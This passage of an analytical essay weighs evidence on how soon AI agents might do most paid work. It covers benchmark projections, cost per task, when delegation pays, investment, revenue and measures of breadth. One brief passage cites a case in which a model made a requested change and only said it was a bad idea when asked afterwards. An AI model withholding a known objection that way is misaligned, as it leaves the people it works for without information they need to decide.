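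This result is only weak evidence for the log-odds projection, because it depends on one model, Fable 5.2. The next best models on the November list were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Without Fable 5.2, the top score would have almost exactly matched the slower, straight-line projection. Top scores jump when companies release new models, so a smooth forecast can look very good or very bad depending on the week it is checked.

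The starting pass rate was also uncertain. Six passes out of 240 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, and that uncertainty alone widens the log-odds projection from seven months to roughly 5 to 11 months.

Changes to the agents' set-up also account for some of the rise up to July. If those changes produced half of the rise in log-odds and couldn't be repeated, the models themselves would have been improving at half the speed, and agents would have needed 13 months to get from 15.8% to 50%. The jump to 41.3% makes that less likely, provided that the set-up in November was much the same as in July.

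From 41.3%, the choice of curve matters much less for estimating when agents would pass half the projects. At the average pace since the launch, they would do so around the end of 2026 if log-odds rise steadily, or in early February 2027 if percentage points do. The gap widens again at 90%, which they would reach in about late summer 2027 if log-odds rise steadily, or early 2028 if percentage points do.

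According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety has described the score as doubling every three months and suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time is accurate for the past year. The pattern has fitted so well because, at very low scores, steady growth in log-odds is nearly the same as steady doubling. But the score can't keep doubling for another six months, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and a second to 165%.

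### Whether the remaining tasks are like the others

All these projections assume that the projects agents still fail are only a bit harder than the ones they pass, not different in kind. Two invented sets of 100 tasks show why this assumption matters. In the first, AI has a 30% chance of success on every task. In the second, it has a 99% chance on 30 tasks and a 0.4% chance on the other 70. Coverage is 30% in both, so they would get the same headline score.

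If AI improves by 2 log-odds on every task, about as much as the Index's top score rose in its first eight months, coverage of the first set rises to 76%. Coverage of the second set rises only to 32%, because AI already did 30 of its tasks almost perfectly and still fails at the other 70 almost every time. After a total improvement of 6 log-odds, coverage of the second set reaches 73%. Someone tracking the second set would see a long plateau and then a sudden rise. They might mistakenly expect the early successes to spread soon, and then decide during the plateau that they never would.

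A forecaster therefore needs to know how well AI does the work now, how fast it is improving, and how widely the remaining tasks vary in difficulty. Testers can measure that variation by running each task several times and publishing the results for each one. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, which suggests that real tasks fall somewhere between the two invented sets.

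A forecast also has to start from how well models do the kind of work being forecast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Fable 5.2 can pass two fifths of a set of freelance projects, but a forecast for Epoch's work should start from its results on Epoch's tasks.

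For most paid work, all three numbers are missing. If the faster projection is right, and if the Index represented everything in the jobs people can do from home, which it doesn't, agents would do 90% of that work by late summer 2027. Those jobs account for 46% of US wages, so AI would do about 41% of all work by value. To reach half, it would also need to do 16% of the work in all other jobs. Much of that work is physical, and the rate for Tesla's cars, which comes from one company in early 2025, is a very weak basis for guessing how long it would take.

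## Spending per task and spending on development

In the projections for freelance projects, a higher score counts as a sign of a better AI system, but part of the rise in scores may have come from larger budgets per task. The difference matters to an employer because she has to pay that budget for every task, whereas a developer pays to train a model once and can spread the cost over all its users.

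### The same budget for every model

The simplest way to separate the two causes is to hold the budget fixed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems associated with Paul Erdős, picked the open ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model solves a conjecture by writing a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

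GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The gap is probably not luck, because Astra solved those two in all ten attempts it eventually made at them. At $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Even a fixed budget can be hard to enforce. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the researchers calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the attempts that ran to the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but the researchers didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over budget. Counting it would have raised the same model's score by half.

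They then ran Astra again, less systematically, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, so about 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts.

The extra spending also seems to have helped with a few problems at the edge of Astra's ability and, so far, hardly at all with the rest. Astra solved the three additional problems in four of its ten attempts at them, so another try or a bigger budget was worthwhile. In 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, it solved none.

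By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch lists the 17 separately from its official runs because they include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. Comparing them with Astra's original two therefore doesn't show that AI became eight times better at these problems in about two months. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies often announce the problems AI has solved without saying how many it tried or what the attempts cost. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a success rate.

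### Larger budgets for larger jobs

A fixed budget can also hide progress, because bigger jobs cost more whether a person or an AI does them. The example below compares three invented models with a person who charges $100 an hour.

| Model | Longest task it can do | Person's price | Model's cost | Model's cost as a share of the person's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | $100 | $10 | 10% |
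| B | 8 hours | $800 | $80 | 10% |
| C | 8 hours | $800 | $800 | 100% |

With a limit of $10 per task, B and C would both fail the eight-hour task. But B does a bigger job than A for the same price, a tenth of what a person costs, and its developer could repeat that gain without making AI less competitive. C costs as much as a person when it does the bigger job, so another gain of the same kind would make it too expensive to use.

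Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore recommends plotting performance against cost as a share of what a person would charge. If a new model does longer tasks at the same low share, it has improved. If it does better only when it costs a large share of what a person would charge, the gain comes mostly from a bigger budget. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was like B's, with some exceptions, such as advances that helped AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an informed guess, since the essay's charts use invented data.

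In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of time horizons against spending. He divided the cost of a task on which an agent succeeds half the time by the hours the task takes a person. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. The agents' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, but near the limit of what they could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long was about 25 times as expensive. These agents also failed half the time, which doubles the cost of each success.

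Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs rise exponentially as horizons grow, and that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep increasing. He is rightly cautious, because the chart covers few models and METR's prices for some OpenAI models were only estimates, which might make those models look several times too expensive. His data show that each model gets expensive near its limit, but because he didn't plot costs against release dates, they can't show how fast the cost of AI work is changing over time.

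Under Redwood's account, too, a model should become expensive near its limit. The two accounts differ on what happens next. If newer models can do last year's hardest tasks cheaply, the high cost is temporary. If they can't, AI's performance in practical use will keep falling further behind its record scores.

### Whether the price of a task is falling

The price of any given level of performance has been falling fast, while the price of the best performance has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both can happen at once. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next small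 gain needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The researchers also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores of the models that offered the best value rose by 1.30 log-odds a year, but by 0.68 with price held constant. A model that started at 50% would reach 79% in a year at the first rate and 66% at the second, so about half of the progress on this test was associated with higher spending. The gap between the two rates was much smaller on the mathematics test AIME and on SWE-bench Verified. It disappeared on GPQA-Diamond when the researchers looked only at the seven record-setting models, though seven results are too few to separate the effect of price from the effect of time.

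Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives an example of falling costs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to score around 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Developers had trained models to reason more briefly and taught small models to imitate large ones, and hardware had improved. If a task costs $50,000 when AI first manages it and the price falls tenfold a year, it will cost $500 two years later.

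Epoch also gives reasons the fall may be slower than it looks. Small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it.

Prices have fallen more slowly for the market as a whole. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the listed price per token for models of a given quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. For comparison, a fivefold fall is 80% and a tenfold fall is 90%. Zhu averages across models of every quality, while the faster estimates mostly follow the cheapest models that reach a given score. Zhu's index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

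A newer model may use more tokens per task, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but concluded that the data don't show whether it rose or fell, and withdrew a result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Epoch estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's data don't contradict this estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

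An employer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model probably pays several times less each year for work AI could already do. At that rate, an AI system that costs five times as much as a person today might cost the same in about a year. But Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to paid work, is uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall in price.

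### When it pays to delegate

An employer can save money with an unreliable AI system if someone checks its work and a person redoes whatever it gets wrong. Let *H* be the cost of having a person do the task, *p* the AI's success rate, *A* the cost of one AI attempt, and *K* the cost of checking it. If the employer always tries AI first, the average cost is

*A* + *K* + (1 − *p*)*H*

This is less than *H* when

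*A* + *K* < *pH*

An AI system is worth trying on a task if running it and checking the result together cost less than the success rate times what it costs to have a human do the task. For example, if a human would do the task for $500 and the AI does it correctly 80% of the time, running the AI and checking its result must together cost less than $400.

The Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are worth about $144,000, or $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and other models up to $50.

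| Agent | Automation rate | *pH* for a $600 project | Budget cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If every run had cost as much as the cap, delegating to Fable 5 would have lost about $55 per project and delegating to Opus 4.8 would have broken even, not counting the cost of checking the work. But the Center set the caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so the typical run cost less, and Fable 5 may well have been worth using. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, which makes *pH* $248. That would cover even a $150 run and leave almost $100 for checking the work.

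Checking was fairly cheap when the Index launched. The judges spent 11 minutes per project, which would cost about $4 at the freelancers' rate of roughly $21 an hour. Real clients may need longer, and they can't yet use an automated judge instead. Checking also limits the benefit of cheaper AI, because even if the AI attempt were free, delegation would cost more than it saved on any task where *K* was larger than *pH*.

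The average price is also higher than that of a typical project. The median was only $200, for which Fable 5's *pH* is $32. If a run and a check together cost $50, delegating to Fable 5 pays only for projects worth more than about $316 (50 ÷ 0.158). Mazeika and colleagues avoid relying on the average by measuring dollars earned, the total price of the projects an agent passes. At launch, Manus earned about $7 per project attempted, whereas multiplying its pass rate by the average price of about $600 gives $15.

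Their other economic measure, "autoflation", is the percentage fall in the total cost of all 240 projects if a client uses the cheapest successful method for each. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which assumes the client knows in advance where AI will succeed. Suppose each Fable 5 run costs $50 and its 38 successes are on projects of average price, about $600. The client saves $550 on each, or $20,900 in total, so autoflation is about 14.5%. But a client who has to try AI on all 240 projects also pays $10,100 for the failures, which cuts the saving to $10,800, or 7.5%, before counting the cost of checking the work. Clients who can predict which projects suit AI will save more, so knowing where an agent fails can save as much money as switching to a cheaper agent.

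The condition can be too strict because it treats a failed attempt as worthless. METR roughly estimated that a person could fix rejected code in about a third of the original time. If every failed freelance project were that easy to fix, Fable 5 would be worth up to about $430 per $600 project instead of $95. Many of its failures were probably much further from usable, but even a modest number of good drafts among them could change the answer.

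It can also be too lenient, because it assumes the check catches every failure. In the $500 example, suppose the checker misses a quarter of the failures and each missed one costs the employer $5,000. Missed failures then happen on 5% of tasks and cost an average of $250 per task. Paying a person to redo the 15% of tasks with detected failures adds an average of $75 per task, so the most the employer can spend on AI and checking falls from $400 to $175. In work like payroll, the cost of undetected mistakes may matter far more than the price of the AI.

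### Large investments as a sign that the goal is near

The condition includes only what an employer pays to use a model. Developers also spend heavily on building the next one, and people often treat that spending as evidence that AI will soon do most work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on chips and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though not all of this spending is for development.

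The argument that companies wouldn't spend so much unless the goal were near has some merit. Executives see models months before the public does and have other evidence that outsiders lack. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company that buys them must expect to make money from them within a few years.

But it doesn't need to expect that AI will do most work. The percentages in the Iceberg Index imply that US wages total about $10 trillion a year. Anthropic's $40 billion is 0.4% of that. Suppose all the companies that build and run AI systems together spent twenty times as much, or $800 billion. They could recover the money if customers around the world paid them the equivalent of 8% of US wages. Customers might pay that much for AI that helps with many jobs but takes over few of them.

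Investors may also make a large bet on an unlikely outcome. A company with a 5% chance of gaining $10 trillion could rationally spend up to $500 billion on it, if it could afford to lose the money. Outsiders therefore can't tell how likely a company thinks the outcome is from the size of its bet. Competition can push spending higher, since a company that doubts AGI is near may keep buying chips for fear of losing customers to a rival. The companies that spend the most will also tend to be the most optimistic, and their optimism may be mistaken.

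Investment in AI is reasonable evidence that well-informed people expect demand for it to grow a lot. It would be much stronger evidence that AI will do most paid work if the spending were too large to be repaid any other way.

### More computation, more capability

Another argument is that known increases in the computation bought with development spending should bring roughly predictable gains in capability, if capability has risen steadily with computation so far. Outsiders can forecast the supply of computation better than they can forecast inventions, because new data centres and chip orders take a long time to complete. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom's shipments of one type of AI chip rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

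Research that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that benchmark scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training computation. In the middle of the curve, increasing computation from 100 to 1,000 units therefore raises scores about as much as increasing it from 10 to 100, but costs ten times as much. Steady progress from computation alone requires spending to keep multiplying.

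Anthropic's spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $40 billion to $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028, $2.6 trillion in 2029 and about $10 trillion in 2030, as much as all US wages.

Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, because developers also benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability to about a third each year. They also use an estimate that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computation. The table applies both figures to training as well, which is a rough assumption.

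| Source of growth | Multiple per year | Factors of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, at Anthropic's rate | 4 | 0.60 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 0.48 |
| **All three** | about 17 | 1.23 |
| **Without growth in spending** | about 4 | 0.63 |

If each factor of ten brings the same gain, progress would be about half as fast once spending levelled off. It could slow further, because researchers need computation to find and test better algorithms. But AI could also speed up that research. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, that would add another 0.48 factors of ten a year and almost make up for the lost growth in spending. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved nearly twice as fast is a reason to take this possibility seriously. However, Anthropic was rapidly increasing its spending at the time, so the finding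 can't show what would happen without more chips.

The gain from each tenfold increase in computation also depends on how developers use it. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Epoch AI describes Ord's estimate of the gains from this training, based on charts OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In log-odds, the second gain is about half the first, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

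If that were typical, further progress through reinforcement learning would soon become unaffordable. Epoch thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude this. OpenAI's charts describe an early system and omit the numbers from one axis. In another study, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one for the same increase in computation. Developers have also learned a lot about reinforcement learning since o1, so Ord's figure of 10,000 may be far too high for current models, but outsiders don't have the data to make a good estimate.

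Even with a reliable forecast of benchmark scores, we couldn't predict when AI will be able to do most paid work, for the reasons in the previous section. More chips also let companies run more copies of the models they have. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, faster than computing capacity as a whole. Running more copies lets AI do more of the work it can already do, such as bookkeeping, but doesn't necessarily enable it to do new kinds of work, such as repairing boilers.

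### Revenue as a measure of work done

Revenue may be the best of the three kinds of financial evidence, because customers are paying for what AI does now. A business that renews its contract has presumably found the system useful on its own messy files and unwritten rules, which most benchmarks leave out. Revenue also reflects thousands of uses that no test maker would think to include. People who believe AI is close to doing most work can reasonably argue that if revenue keeps multiplying, it will eventually equal a large share of wages.

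Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much work AI does, because AI companies may charge much more or much less than a person would for the same work. If they earn $100 billion a year from work that people in the US would otherwise have done, those people might have been paid much more or much less than $100 billion for it.

| AI's price as a share of a person's | What people would have charged for the work | Share of US wages |
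|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 billion | 1% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | 10% |
| 2% | $5 trillion | 50% |

The same revenue could therefore mean that AI does 1% of the country's work or half of it. Prices do vary this much. In Ord's data, Grok 4 cost as little as a third of 1% of the human rate, while o3 near its limit cost almost three times that rate.

Revenue usually understates the work done when AI companies compete hard on price. If the price of a task falls to a fifth in a year and customers buy five times as many tasks, AI does five times as much work but revenue stays the same. Revenue can overstate the work done when customers pay for failed attempts, experiments, entertainment or homework. Adding up companies' revenue can also count the same work twice. If a software company pays Anthropic $60 to use Claude and sells the result for $100, the two companies report a total of $160 for work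 that the customer bought for $100. Revenue from customers abroad isn't comparable with US wages.

Some of what AI does is also work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use that total spending rises. Companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and generating more code. That code may be useful, but if no company would have hired programmers to write it, it doesn't replace existing work.

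If growth that fast continued, spending would rise from $100 billion to half of US wages in a little over three years, since that takes between five and six doublings at seven months each. Forecasters who extrapolate revenue can fairly reply to sceptics that a small share today could become a very large one soon, just as a low pass rate could become a high one.

But customers have to keep finding enough money. Although a company can try AI out of its spare budget, employers as a whole could spend trillions only if AI saved or earned them most of that money. The delegation condition limits what they will pay, because an AI attempt and its check must together cost less than the success rate times the human cost. Revenue can keep doubling only while AI succeeds at more work or employers find more work it can already do. If customers' spending slows, developers will have less money for chips,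 and the slowdown in the earlier table could begin well before 2030.

The kind of figure also matters when revenue is used as evidence. News reports often give a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and some rely on unnamed sources. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be far above its actual revenue for the past year. If the companies published how many tasks their customers completed and what people would have charged for them, outsiders could convert revenue into an estimate of work done.

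## Measures that keep breadth and speed apart

Of the tests described so far, the Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring both how much work AI can do and how fast that is changing. But it includes only freelance work, and its makers changed the agents' set-up between rounds. A measure built for the purpose would keep the kinds of work, the success standard and the budget per task the same in every round, and report coverage and improvement separately.

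### Two ways to gain eight points

Suppose all paid work falls into five fields of equal weight, and a field counts as covered once an AI system succeeds at 80% or more of its tasks. The table shows two made-up ways the system might improve over a year. It gets better at everything on path X, but only at graphic design on path Y.

| Field | Success rate at the start | After path X | After path Y |
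|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Bookkeeping | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Graphic design | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Sales | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Plumbing | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Here are four ways to sum up the same results.

| Measure | Start | Path X | Path Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Average gain in log-odds | | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Coverage (fields at 80% or more) | 40% | 40% | 60% |
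| Weakest field | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Both paths raise the average success rate by eight points, so the average alone can't distinguish them. In log-odds, path X looks two and a half times as fast. Its gains in the five fields are 1.65, 1.21, 0.81, 0.46 and 0.42, and over 60% of the total comes from translation and bookkeeping, which the system could already do. Those gains may be worth a lot to an employer, since translation failures fall from one task in 20 to one in 100. But the system still covers only two of the five fields on path X, while on path Y it covers three, despite a smaller average gain in log-odds.

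The weakest field hardly changes on either path, but it matters only for a claim about all work.

Coverage misses progress that falls short of the standard. On path X, graphic design gets halfway to the standard and coverage stays at 40%. Coverage also depends on which standard is chosen. At 90% instead of 80%, path X would raise coverage from 20% to 40% by bringing bookkeeping up to the standard, while path Y would leave it at 20%. A tester should therefore report coverage at two or more standards, along with the success rate in each field.

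Forecasts are also better when they use the separate rates. If path X's gains repeated every year, graphic design would reach 80% in the third year, sales in the eighth and plumbing in the thirteenth. A forecaster who applied the average gain of 0.91 to every field would expect plumbing to get there in the sixth.

### Tasks gained, tasks lost and tasks done better

Testers can also separate the two kinds of progress task by task. Suppose they give last year's best system and this year's the same 500 tasks and the same budget.

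| | Done this year | Not done this year |
|---|---|---|
| **Done last year** | 200 | 15 |
| **Not done last year** | 60 | 225 |

Coverage has risen from 43% (215 tasks) to 52% (260). The newer system did 60 tasks that the older one failed, but failed 15 that the older one did. An employer who has already handed those 15 over to AI may care more about them than about the 60 new ones. Some of these changes will be luck, so the testers should run each task several times. Among the 200 tasks that both systems did, the testers can count how many the newer one does better, faster or more cheaply. Those improvements are a sign of progress, but they don't increase coverage.

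Using the same tasks twice also makes the change easier to measure. If a system gains *g* tasks and loses *l* out of *n*, the change in coverage, with its 95% range, is roughly

(*g* − *l*) ÷ *n* ± 1.96 × √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

which here is 9 points, give or take 3.3. With 500 different tasks each year the margin would be about 6.2 points, because one year's tasks might happen to be easier.

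But reused tasks can leak into the data developers train on. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping test tasks private and having an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. Private tasks are harder for outsiders to criticise, though, so a reasonable compromise is to add fresh tasks every round, drawn in the same way, and publish old ones once they are retired. If a system passes 60% of the reused tasks but only 45% of the fresh ones, leakage is a likely reason. Running last year's system on the fresh tasks would help show whether they are simply harder.

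### Finding the tasks and grading the work

Before testing, the tester chooses a list of kinds of work, their weights and the standard for success. She then selects actual pieces of work to represent the list. If she draws them at random in proportion to wages, the pass rate is coverage by wages and needs no further weighting.

Existing chatbot requests cover too few kinds of work to supply all the tasks for a test. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public conversations for requests that matched O\*NET's 2,087 work activities, and found at least 50 requests for only 143 of them. They estimate that a search costing 300 times as much would have covered at most 39% of the activities. Testers have to collect tasks for the rest from workers, ideally by choosing both the workers and the moments in their week at random.

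She also has to keep the dull tasks. In Wan and colleagues' benchmarks, giving technical guidance best distinguished good models from bad ones, while maintaining medical records or inventories barely distinguished them. A test designed to rank models might well drop record-keeping, even though employers pay for it.

Expert grading is expensive. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model add up to about a year of full-time work for one expert. A cheaper method is to let an automated judge grade everything and have experts check a random sample of its passes and of its failures. If the judge passes a share *a* of the work, experts confirm a share *r* of those passes, and they would have accepted a share *m* of its failures, then

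coverage = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*m*

For example, the judge passes 200 of 1,000 deliverables, or 20%. Experts check 60 of the passes and confirm 20, then check 80 of the failures and find 2 that are good enough. This lowers the estimated coverage to 8.7%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Grading all 1,000 by hand would roughly halve that margin but take seven times as much expert work. The experts need a new sample every round, because a judge that agreed with people about last year's models may pass far too much of the work from this year's, as happened on the Remote Labor Index.

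The list of tasks also goes out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of its own podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If AI took over the preparation, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions, which an old task list might not mention. Statistical agencies have a similar problem with the basket of goods behind a price index. When they change the basket, they can price the old and new ones in the same period and link the two series. Testers can likewise run one AI system on both task lists. If it covers 60% of the old list and 45% of the new one, the 15-point difference comes from changes in the work, and testers can measure further progress from 45%.

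### Performance and generality

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) was an early proposal to separate depth from breadth. Depth is "performance", or how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth is "generality", which is very close to task coverage and is defined as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

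The performance scale is fairly fine-grained. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, a "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, with "emerging" below them and "superhuman" above. But the breadth scale has only two settings, narrow and general. A system could go from doing 10% of tasks competently to doing 45%, a large change, and still not reach the competent level for general systems, which requires competence at most tasks.

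According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five degrees of generality. Five degrees are better than two, but the percentage of a stated set of tasks that a system can do is a better measure still. A tester could keep the useful part of the 2023 proposal by reporting this percentage for performance at both the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled workers.

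### Profiles of mental abilities

Other researchers have tried to measure breadth by testing abilities instead of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of human mental abilities, each worth 10 points.

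| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The individual scores are much more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none of them came from speed or from storing and retrieving long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on storing memories, and would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A profile of current models would be useful, but in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

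Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing each system only once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of taking the areas from existing theory, because this prevents anyone from passing a system by picking the areas it is good at. But it notes that covering many areas isn't the same as coping with new conditions. A forum post, *a bad definition of agi*, describes a problem that is harder to score: a model was asked to make a change and said it was a bad idea only when asked afterwards. An employer would probably want a worker to raise such an objection before making the change.

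The main problem with using GPT-5's 57% score to judge paid work is that it isn't a share of any work. GPT-5 scored lower on GDPval and far lower on the Remote Labor Index. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't measuring economic value or predicting automation. A system can also do a job despite a missing ability, much as a forgetful person can manage with good notes. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that takes days or weeks, but only a test of such work can show whether they're right.

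### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging lets brilliance in one area hide complete failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, the generalised means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 (taken as a limit) it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* keeps falling it approaches the lowest score. Fourati doesn't recommend using the lowest score alone, because then no progress registers unless the weakest area improves. Instead he averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the table's.)

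These lower numbers depend on a technical choice. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the mean would have been about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but this is weak support because the two scales have no common unit.

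Whether strengths should offset weaknesses depends on what the scores describe. Within one job they often can't, as in the O-ring model. When the scores describe different jobs, weakness in one doesn't reduce what AI can do in another. If AI can do all the bookkeeping in a country, that work is covered even if AI can't fix a tap. Fourati's measure is therefore a reasonable summary of a mind's abilities, but it measures coverage poorly. A simple weighted count is the right choice for coverage.

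### Matching abilities to tasks

The General Scales framework comes closer to connecting abilities with work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that an average score is a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular question. A model with 79.8% on a mathematics contest might fail an easy problem or solve a hard one. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, social understanding or knowledge of natural science. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on these scales, then used 15 models' answers to derive an ability profile for each model.

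Abilities and demands are on the same scales, so they can be compared directly. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. The method predicted success on individual questions better than the alternatives tested, especially for benchmarks not used in its training. Unlike scores on many statistical scales, a model's profile also doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

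Two of the scales could be useful to any tester. "Atypicality" describes how unusual a question is, which helps to detect answers a model may have memorised. "Volume" describes how much work a question combines. For example, ten easy sums marked as one item are harder to get entirely right than one sum, even though they require no more skill at arithmetic.

A tester could in principle rate every O\*NET task on these scales, predict which ones a model can do, and then check a random sample with real work. This would be a more careful way to estimate performance on untested work than guessing. But so far the evidence comes from text questions and models from about 2024, and predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly is much easier than predicting whether an agent will finish a week-long project. The profiles also took fairly little testing to produce, since a much smaller set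 of questions gave consistent results. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose smaller test sets.

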